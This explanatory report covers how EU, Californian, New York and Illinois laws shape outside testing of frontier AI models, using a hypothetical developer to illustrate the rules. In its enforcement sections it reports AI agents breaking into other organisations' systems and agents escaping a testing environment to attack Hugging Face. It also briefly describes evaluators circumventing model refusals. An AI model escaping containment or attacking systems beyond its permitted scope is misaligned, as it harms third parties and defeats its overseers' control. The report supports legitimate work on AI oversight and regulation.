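# How expected legal requirements shape external testing at frontier AI companies

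## What external evaluation is and when each legal duty begins

External evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by people outside the company that built it. By the end of 2023, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had let outsiders test some of their models before release, though no law required it. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) now have laws that affect how companies test their most capable models. A US presidential order also did so from October 2023 until January 2025. Some of the duties in these laws already apply, others start on 1 January 2027, and two of the Illinois duties start in 2028.

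Companies have therefore done much of their testing while rules were expected but not yet in force. Whether the expected rules explain the testing depends on what each rule requires and when its duties begin, which is not always obvious.

### Models, tests and testers

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company adjusts during training until the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into a useful output. To regulate only the most powerful models, legislators set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and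 a "large" one if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets a lower computation threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which puts the model in the Act's strictest class.

Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what people worry about, but a company can calculate it before the model is finished, and this makes the rule predictable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the frontier by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best available. A model can meet one definition and not the other. A model above the Californian threshold legally remains a frontier model long after its rivals have overtaken it, while a newer, more efficient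 model could match the leaders and stay below the threshold.

Testers look for the harms that lawmakers have in mind. California defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute materially to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The EU's longer list overlaps with California's and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

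To test for such a danger, evaluators usually choose a task that someone causing the harm would have to complete, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. They give the model tools and several attempts, then compare its results with those of skilled people or with a threshold fixed in advance. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal reveals little about ability. Evaluators therefore often try to get around refusals or ask for a version of the model without that training. They test the safeguards separately, for instance by measuring how much effort a determined user needs to break them. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the public gets the model, when the company can still change the model or delay its release.

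Some outside testers are private organisations. METR, a nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research, in London, studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Other testers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025 and by late 2026 went by CAISSI.

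These testers' access varies widely. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Companies that give testers more access typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence what the testers examine, when they examine it and what they publish. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know these arrangements first-hand but whose organisations stand to gain from the demand for outside scrutiny that the paper is meant to create.

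It is also unsettled who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on a July 2026 workshop and was published that October, calls for expertise in the relevant danger, skill in evaluation, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was still working out how to score evaluators on these points and warned that its views might change.

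### Four things a law can require

People often speak of "mandatory testing" as if it were one thing. A law can in fact require a company to do any of the following:

- test its model;
- have outsiders test its model;
- disclose whether outsiders took part in the testing;
- submit to a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks whether the company has followed the law or its own published safety rules.

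An evaluator tests what a model can do, while a compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it was supposed to do, which in principle may not require running the model. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly. In their "frontier AI auditing", outsiders verify a company's safety and security claims and also evaluate its systems and practices, with deep access to confidential information. They sort these audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest level.

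A hypothetical company, Larkfield, shows how a developer can meet some of the four requirements without meeting others. Larkfield has revenue of $2 billion and has just trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Before release, its own staff spend three weeks testing whether the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the results stay below the danger thresholds that Larkfield has set. This meets any duty to test, but Larkfield would fail a duty to use external evaluators because it used none. Its published report then states that no third parties took part in the assessments. California requires a summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, so this statement meets the disclosure duty in full.

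Larkfield also promises in its published safety rules to run a new round of tests after every major update. In June a competitor launches a strong product, and Larkfield ships an update without the tests. Its hired auditor finds the gap in the release records. Larkfield has broken its own rules but met its duty to undergo an audit. Suppose that a year later it gives an outside group a full month with an unreleased model, then leaves this out of its report. It is in breach of the disclosure law, even though it does more external testing than most of its rivals.

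Company reports will probably mention outside testers more often once disclosure becomes compulsory, even if the companies run the same number of tests as before. A rise in mentions would not by itself show that testing had increased.

The state laws are mostly about disclosure. Each requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. None directly orders the company to test, but the duty arises indirectly because the company must describe how it finds out whether a model is dangerous, follow that description and publish summaries of the results. The framework must also cover the company's approach to using third parties. The laws don't require it to hire any, though this provision could be read as assuming that it will use some.

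Illinois goes further and requires a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a change from transparency to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must verify the company's compliance with the statute's rules on frameworks and reports, but does not have to test the model.

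### From bill to enforceable duty

After a legislature enacts a proposed rule, the rule becomes applicable when companies have a legal duty to obey it, and enforceable when an authority can penalise those that do not. Both usually happen on the same day, but they can happen on different days.

Legislation can move at an uneven pace, as it did in Illinois. According to LegiScan's bill history (*IL SB0315*), a senator filed the bill in January 2025, and it stalled that April. It came back in May 2026, and within three weeks the Senate adopted four amendments and both chambers passed the bill, the House by 110 votes to none. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. A company that started preparing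 on the day the bill was signed would have nearly eighteen months before the audit duty began.

Legislators can also narrow a proposal before it becomes law. As introduced, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed that clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A company that hired auditors in expectation of the New York law would have prepared for a duty that never became law. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also moved the start date from the ninetieth day after signature to 1 January 2027. Some summaries don't reflect these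 changes. For example, Levi and colleagues still give New York a threshold of 100 casualties, but the final text sets it at 50.

California moved faster. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

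A company clearly acts before a rule binds it if the rule is still a proposal, or has passed but does not yet apply. The EU is harder to classify because the AI Act's duties for providers of the most advanced models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that during that year companies had to notify the Commission of such models and assess and mitigate their systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, which the Commission published in July 2025. The AI Office collected information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It could not yet demand documents or access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose a fine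 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

The Act bound companies throughout that year, but it could not yet be enforced against them. Testing during the year therefore counts as anticipatory compliance, which means doing what a rule requires before anyone can enforce it against you. But it is weaker evidence that expectation alone can move a company than testing done while a law is only a proposal, because these companies already had a legal duty, were in regular contact with their future enforcer, and could expect questions later about what they had done in the meantime. The European Commission played down the change of August 2026, when enforcement powers began, saying that the dialogues would go on as before. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI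 Office's first requests for information*.

The table lists the main instruments. It includes the 2023 order, which required developers to report the results of safety tests to the federal government, though people often suppose it required more.

| Instrument | Dates | Test the model | Have outsiders test it | Disclose outsiders' role | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Signed 30 Oct 2023; revoked 20 Jan 2025 | Report results only | No | No | No |
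| EU AI Act and Code | Duties apply 2 Aug 2025; enforceable 2 Aug 2026 | Yes | Through the Code, with exceptions | To the AI Office | No |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 Sept 2025; in effect 1 Jan 2026 | Indirectly | No | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 Dec 2025, final text 27 March 2026; in effect 1 Jan 2027 | Indirectly | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in effect 1 Jan 2027 | Indirectly, from 2028 | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 1 Jan 2028 |

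Only the European entry contains anything close to a duty to let outsiders test a model, and it is in a code that companies can decline to sign. Yet the leading developers have let outsiders test their models on both sides of the Atlantic.

### Two questions and three views

Do companies have their models tested because they expect a law to require it? Does complying early give a company influence over the final rules? These questions can have different answers. A company might test only because it expects a law, yet have no influence on what the law says. Or it might test for other reasons, and legislators might later base the law on its practice.

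Some people think companies test because binding rules are coming and it is cheaper to be ready. Others think companies began testing for scientific, commercial or reputational reasons, and that legislators have mostly written down what the leading companies already did. A third view is that companies comply early so they can shape the final rules to suit the way they already work.

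## The view that companies test because binding rules are coming

The European Union provides the strongest case for this view, because its Code of Practice comes close to requiring outside testers. If the view is right, companies that signed the Code should use external evaluators more than companies that did not, and they should have used them more as the August 2026 start of enforcement approached.

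### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods. The company must also carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and document the results. The article also covers reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity, but it never mentions outsiders. Recital 114, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, allows the testing to be internal or external. A company could therefore meet the wording of the Act using only its own staff.

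Legislators deliberately kept the Act broad and left the Code to fill in the detail. According to the think tank interface, very specific rules for a fast-moving technology can be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but the European Commission says in its questions and answers on the Code that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. These positions are consistent if hiring outsiders is one way to meet the Act's duties rather than a separate duty. In its later report on the July 2026 workshop, the Commission called external evaluators "a key element" in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and it cited both Article 55 and the Code. On that reading, even a company that never signed the Code might have to explain why it used no outsiders.

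Following the Code gives a company less legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. Article 55 lets a company rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A company that meets a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the law treats it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Code gives no such presumption. Its text states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could accept that a signatory had followed every measure and still find that it had broken the Act.

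Signing the Code has practical benefits, and signatories can withdraw at any time. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement of signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

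The binding rule requires companies to evaluate, and outside testing is part of the easiest way to show that they have done so. This makes the view somewhat weaker than its usual wording suggests, but companies still have an incentive to use outside testing.

### Outside evaluation before release

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. This requirement applies when a signatory carries out a full risk assessment, which it must do at least before it places a model on the EU market. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks;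 and harmful manipulation. A signatory may have to add others. The appendix does not specify a minimum number of evaluators or how much of the testing they must do.

Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. These criteria cover competence and confidentiality but not independence, which the AI Office's planned scoring would add. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss the requirements on 12 June 2026, seven weeks before enforcement began. Companies that hired evaluators during the Code's first year did not know how the AI Office would rate those evaluators.

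Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators should receive. Depending on the risk, this can include:

- the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers;
- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards;
- information about the training data, the model's standing instructions and earlier test results;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help to run the tests properly and repeat them.

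The evaluators also need time, and the text gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" qualify most of the other items too, which leaves a signatory considerable room to decide how much access is enough. The signatory may not store or analyse test runs by evaluators working under Appendix 3.5 without the evaluators' permission.

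There are two exceptions. A signatory needs no outside evaluators for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment since. The company must also know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass three checks:

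- the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. If a new flagship is clearly better than its predecessor at biology or hacking, the company can't use the exception for those risks.

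The other exception applies when a signatory looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It can then proceed without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How often companies will need this exception depends on how many qualified evaluators there are.

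A signatory that uses either exception must justify it in a Model Report, which normally reaches the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the company used outside evaluators, the report must explain why it chose them, describe the access they had, and include any of their available reports that confidentiality allows. It must also state whether and how their findings affected the company's decision to release the model, which the evaluators can't veto.

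### Access after release

The chapter also covers outside evaluation after a model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, to its chain of thought if it has one, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must also publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. Similarly safe models are exempt from this measure too, but there is no exception for a failed search for evaluators.

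The protections for evaluators are stronger at this stage. A signatory may not train its models on evaluators' work without their express permission. If evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data, the signatory may not retaliate against them in court or by technical means like cutting off their access. Normally it can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections would be a change from the one-off contracts that Brundage and colleagues describe, under which companies can influence what testers publish.

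### One release under the Code

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with revenue of $2 billion, has signed the Code and wants to release a new flagship model in Europe in early November. Its previous model went through the full assessment a year earlier and can serve as a reference.

In August, Larkfield's staff compare the two models on each of the four risks. The new model scores the same as the old one on manipulation, and nobody can think of a new way for it to do harm, so Larkfield needs no outside evaluators for that risk. The new model scores clearly higher on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

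Larkfield already works with one group that tests for biological risks and another that tests for cyberattacks. Both get four weeks in September to test a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Larkfield knows of no suitable group to test for loss of control, so it opens a public call for 20 business days. Two groups apply, but neither has adequate information security. If either had qualified, its 20 business days of testing would not have started until October. The call and the tests would have taken eight weeks in total, plus the time to agree a contract.

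Larkfield can now rely on the second exception, but this leaves its internal tests for loss of control without an outside check. Those tests put the model slightly below the company's danger threshold. Without an outside check, Larkfield decides that this is too close and adds monitoring before it goes ahead. The cyber evaluators have found a way around one of the safeguards, which Larkfield fixes. The Model Report has to cover the comparison on manipulation, the failed search, what access the two groups had and how their findings affected the decision. After the release in November, Larkfield must open the model to more evaluators under its published criteria.

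A developer that wanted to meet its November date would have to start planning by the summer. Much of the case for anticipatory compliance depends on this kind of lead time.

### Who signed, and what the first year required

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, though Article 56 of the EU AI Act had called for it by 2 May. If no adequate code had existed by 2 August, the Commission could have set common rules itself. Companies therefore had to choose between a code they had been able to comment on and rules the Commission might write later.

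If a signatory didn't carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it to comply. The European Commission added in its questions and answers that it would not reproach such a company for violating the Act during the first year. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Appendix 3.5 probably matters to only some of them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, according to their statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

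xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta signed nothing. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported. If that were true it would support the view, because it would mean that companies gave in to pressure from a regulator. But Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could say no. The xAI case is informative in a different way, since the company accepted the one chapter that contains the rule on outside evaluators and turned down the other two. Whatever put it off, it was not external evaluation.

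Companies' own explanations are weak evidence of why they signed the Code. xAI's announcement, quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, began by saying that the company "supports AI safety", but a company that signed only to get easier supervision might well have said the same. The Model Reports would be better evidence, because they must explain how outsiders took part and whether it made a difference. But the AI Office has to treat these reports as confidential, and signatories have to publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce a risk, so it is hard for the public to tell what signing changed.

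### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained new powers on 2 August 2026. The one most relevant to external evaluation is in Article 92, which lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. A company that brings in no outside evaluators may therefore have its model evaluated by experts the Commission has chosen. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) also reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For Larkfield, 3% would be $60 million.

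The AI Office began by requesting information from companies on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. She added that it had not written to every developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

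These requests are good evidence for part of the view. They show that the regulator asks about outside testing and that it excused companies that cooperated early from some of the formal questions. But the requests came too late to explain why any company had started using outside testers.

The Commission's tone hardened over the following weeks, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the Commission asked both companies for information, and Virkkunen urged developers to release new models only after they had passed safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It was less clear whether the Act covered the break-ins,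 and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies at all to a model that escapes its testing environment.

Limited staffing is another weakness. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. A small team can still send letters to the handful of companies it needs to watch and read their reports. But if it can rarely run its own tests, a developer that gives outside testers two weeks and limited access may have little reason to fear enforcement.

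### The argument and its weak points

The existence of a law doesn't by itself explain why a company would bring in outsiders before anyone could penalise it for not doing so. To explain this, the argument relies on four premises.

**Companies could foresee a duty to evaluate their models.** The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a year before its duties for general-purpose models applied. Drafting of the Code began before those duties applied, in a process that any large developer could follow and that eventually drew more than 1,400 participants. But the Act lets companies evaluate their models in-house. The provisions on outside testers depended on the Code, which went through several drafts and which nobody had to sign. EU deadlines can also slip. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI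 systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models did begin on time, but a company planning in 2024 could not have been sure that they would.

**Arranging evaluators takes longer than the notice given.** The Code was published only 16 business days before the Act's duties began to apply. It suggests 20 business days for the testing alone, so a company that waited for the final text would have been late. In practice, the deadline was less strict, because the promise of good faith gave signatories more than a year before they risked a fine, and two years for older models. The need for lead time can explain why a company would start some months early, but it can't easily explain the external testing that leading developers had already allowed by the end of 2023, before the Act became law.

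**Companies release one model worldwide.** Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company will usually build one and sell it everywhere. If it must assess that model before the European release and wants to launch everywhere on the same day, the European timetable governs the whole launch. But a company can release a model in Europe some weeks later than elsewhere, or not release it there at all. Outsiders can't always tell which it has done. Cornelißen notes, for example, that the Commission declined to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. A single worldwide release also makes it harder to tell why a company ran a test, because the same evaluation may satisfy a European rule, an agreement with AISI and a large customer.

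**Testing early reduces the work needed later.** A company that has already arranged contracts and secure access with evaluators can test its next model faster. Under the Code, a model that has been through the full assessment can serve as the reference for later ones, some of which will then need no outside evaluation. Signatories also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that still hold.

Companies gained much less by starting external testing before the Code existed. Any model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as a reference, whether or not an outsider ever tested it, if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer that paid for external evaluations in 2024 therefore gained no advantage on this point over a rival that paid for none. It might have gained experience, but it also risked the AI Office later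 finding its evaluators insufficiently independent.

The biggest burden of testing may be delay, which early preparation reduces but doesn't remove. AFP's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026), published ten weeks after fines became possible, reports Virkkunen's complaint that global competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing their models. This was her impression, and a commissioner with new powers has reasons to stress the need for them. But if she is right, the pressure to launch can outweigh even a rule that is already enforceable, and a rule still a year or two away would presumably have less influence.

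## The view that practice came first and the law records it

Leading developers were letting outsiders test some of their models by the end of 2023, nearly two years before California passed SB 53. According to the second view, legislators saw what these companies were doing and wrote it into law. SB 53 is the best example of this, because both the bill's author and one of the companies it regulates described it that way.

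### From promises to statute

Before there was a statute, companies made promises to governments. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in assessing those risks. Breaking either promise carried no legal penalty.

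In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. The New York State Senate's text repeats this finding almost word for word. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also described it as codifying earlier commitments.

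Another argument for this view is that SB 53 requires less than the leading companies were already doing. A company can obey the law without any external testing, so the law can hardly be the reason companies test externally. Some companies also go well beyond what any state law requires. Anthropic, for example, has since given a team from METR employee-like access to evaluate the safety of its systems.

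But the statements are less direct evidence than they seem, because neither statement mentions outside testers. The legislature's finding is about frameworks, and Anthropic's examples are its own framework and its system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. Legislators took at least some of their interest in outside assessment from a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited that group's advice on third-party assessment when it added an audit clause, which was later dropped.

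Both sides also had reasons to describe the bill as codifying existing practice. The description makes a bill sound easy to obey, which helps its author, and a company that already complies benefits when its rivals have to do the same. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office used nearly the same words about SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 1047 would have made large companies liable for catastrophic harm, while SB 53 concentrates on transparency. A description used for two such different bills is weak evidence of what either one took from existing practice.

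Companies also made the voluntary promises with some expectation of regulation. When the White House obtained them in 2023, it was already preparing the executive order it issued that October.

### What California requires about outsiders

Two clauses of SB 53 concern outside testers, and both apply only to large frontier developers. The first requires the company's framework to describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether its safeguards work. The second requires the company to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report.

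A company can lawfully write "none" under that heading, as in the hypothetical case of Larkfield. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the clause as covering third-party evaluators "if any", and the Act encourages but does not require companies to match industry best practice in their disclosures. The Act also does not define "third-party evaluator" or "extent". A company could presumably count a government institute, a paid contractor or an academic who had access to the model for two days, and describe the work in one sentence. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it explains the removal where it can and keeps the full version for five years.

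The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.05% of Larkfield's annual revenue, whereas an EU fine could reach 3%.

The public report is due only when a company releases a model. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so a company can share an early version with testers without publishing anything first. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a report on it. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries don't have to mention outsiders.

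Federal rules can replace only one of these duties, the duty to report serious incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule then counts as complying with California's, but if it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks the state law. This option does not cover frameworks or transparency reports, so a company that lets CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluate a model must still publish its Californian transparency report, where it would presumably list CAISI among its testers.

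### What New York adds

The amended RAISE Act copies California's clause on the extent of third-party involvement word for word. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But New York's wording differs slightly in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the use of third parties, so a single vague sentence might be riskier there than in California.

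The larger difference is a new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's ownership and contacts, not its testing, and the company must renew it every two years. Developers must report serious incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation of the Act's main duties and $3 million for later ones.

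The New York State Senate's text also lets the office make rules and consider new reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably use this power to require more detail about outside testers, but not to make companies hire them. From 2028, the office must report every year and recommend any changes to the law. California has no equivalent body. Its Department of Technology reviews the Act's definitions each year but can only make recommendations to the legislature. A company that expects disclosure rules to tighten therefore has more reason to prepare for changes in New York than in California, even though the two texts are nearly the same today.

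### How disclosure can change behaviour

Even a duty to disclose can influence a company that would rather not test with outsiders, so these laws can do more than record what companies already did.

One reason is that the law makes it visible when a company uses no outside testers. When reports were voluntary, a company that didn't mention outside testers might still have used them. Under SB 53, every large developer has to report on its use of them, and customers, journalists and legislators can compare the answers. A company may hire an evaluator just to avoid being the only one to report "none", and a shallow test would serve this purpose almost as well as a thorough one.

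The other reason is that a published promise becomes enforceable. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises that outside experts will test every new flagship model for biological risks. Skipping the test might have embarrassed Larkfield in 2024, but under SB 53 it could lead to a penalty. Larkfield could drop the promise, but within 30 days it would have to publish the new framework and justify the change.

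But Larkfield also chooses the wording of its framework. If the framework says only that Larkfield "may" consult outsiders "where appropriate", the company can skip them and write "none" in the report without breaking any rule. A cautious legal department might therefore advise it to promise less than it did before. SB 53 could increase outside testing at companies that worry about their reputation, but lead companies that worry about lawsuits to weaken their written commitments.

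When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it warned that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This claim goes further than saying that the law records existing practice. If it is right, companies began testing for their own reasons, but some might have stopped without a law.

### The first year under SB 53

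Anthropic published its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, and was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of the four risks that signatories of the EU Code must consider. OpenAI therefore probably wrote the framework with the EU Code in mind as well as California's law.

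OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards gave the promised tiers. OpenAI assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, its older set of safety rules, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for one of the four risks, loss of control. It accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI said that it was confident of its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

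The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required for a model with high cyber risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was ambiguous.

These are a watchdog's allegations, not official findings, and neither dispute was about outside evaluators. Still, the September dispute somewhat supports the view that practice came first. OpenAI kept assessing its models under the framework it had developed before the law, and the document it wrote for regulators seems to have had little effect on its system cards. But the watchdog could make a legal complaint only because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes.

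Official enforcement has instead followed a security incident. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. His office also said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

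California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law, so SB 53 may still matter in the case. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

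The lawsuit weakens the claim that safety promises are enforceable only because of SB 53. California is trying to hold OpenAI to its public assurances using laws that long predate frontier AI frameworks. But SB 53 does make a framework compulsory, which gives prosecutors a written standard for judging a company's conduct.

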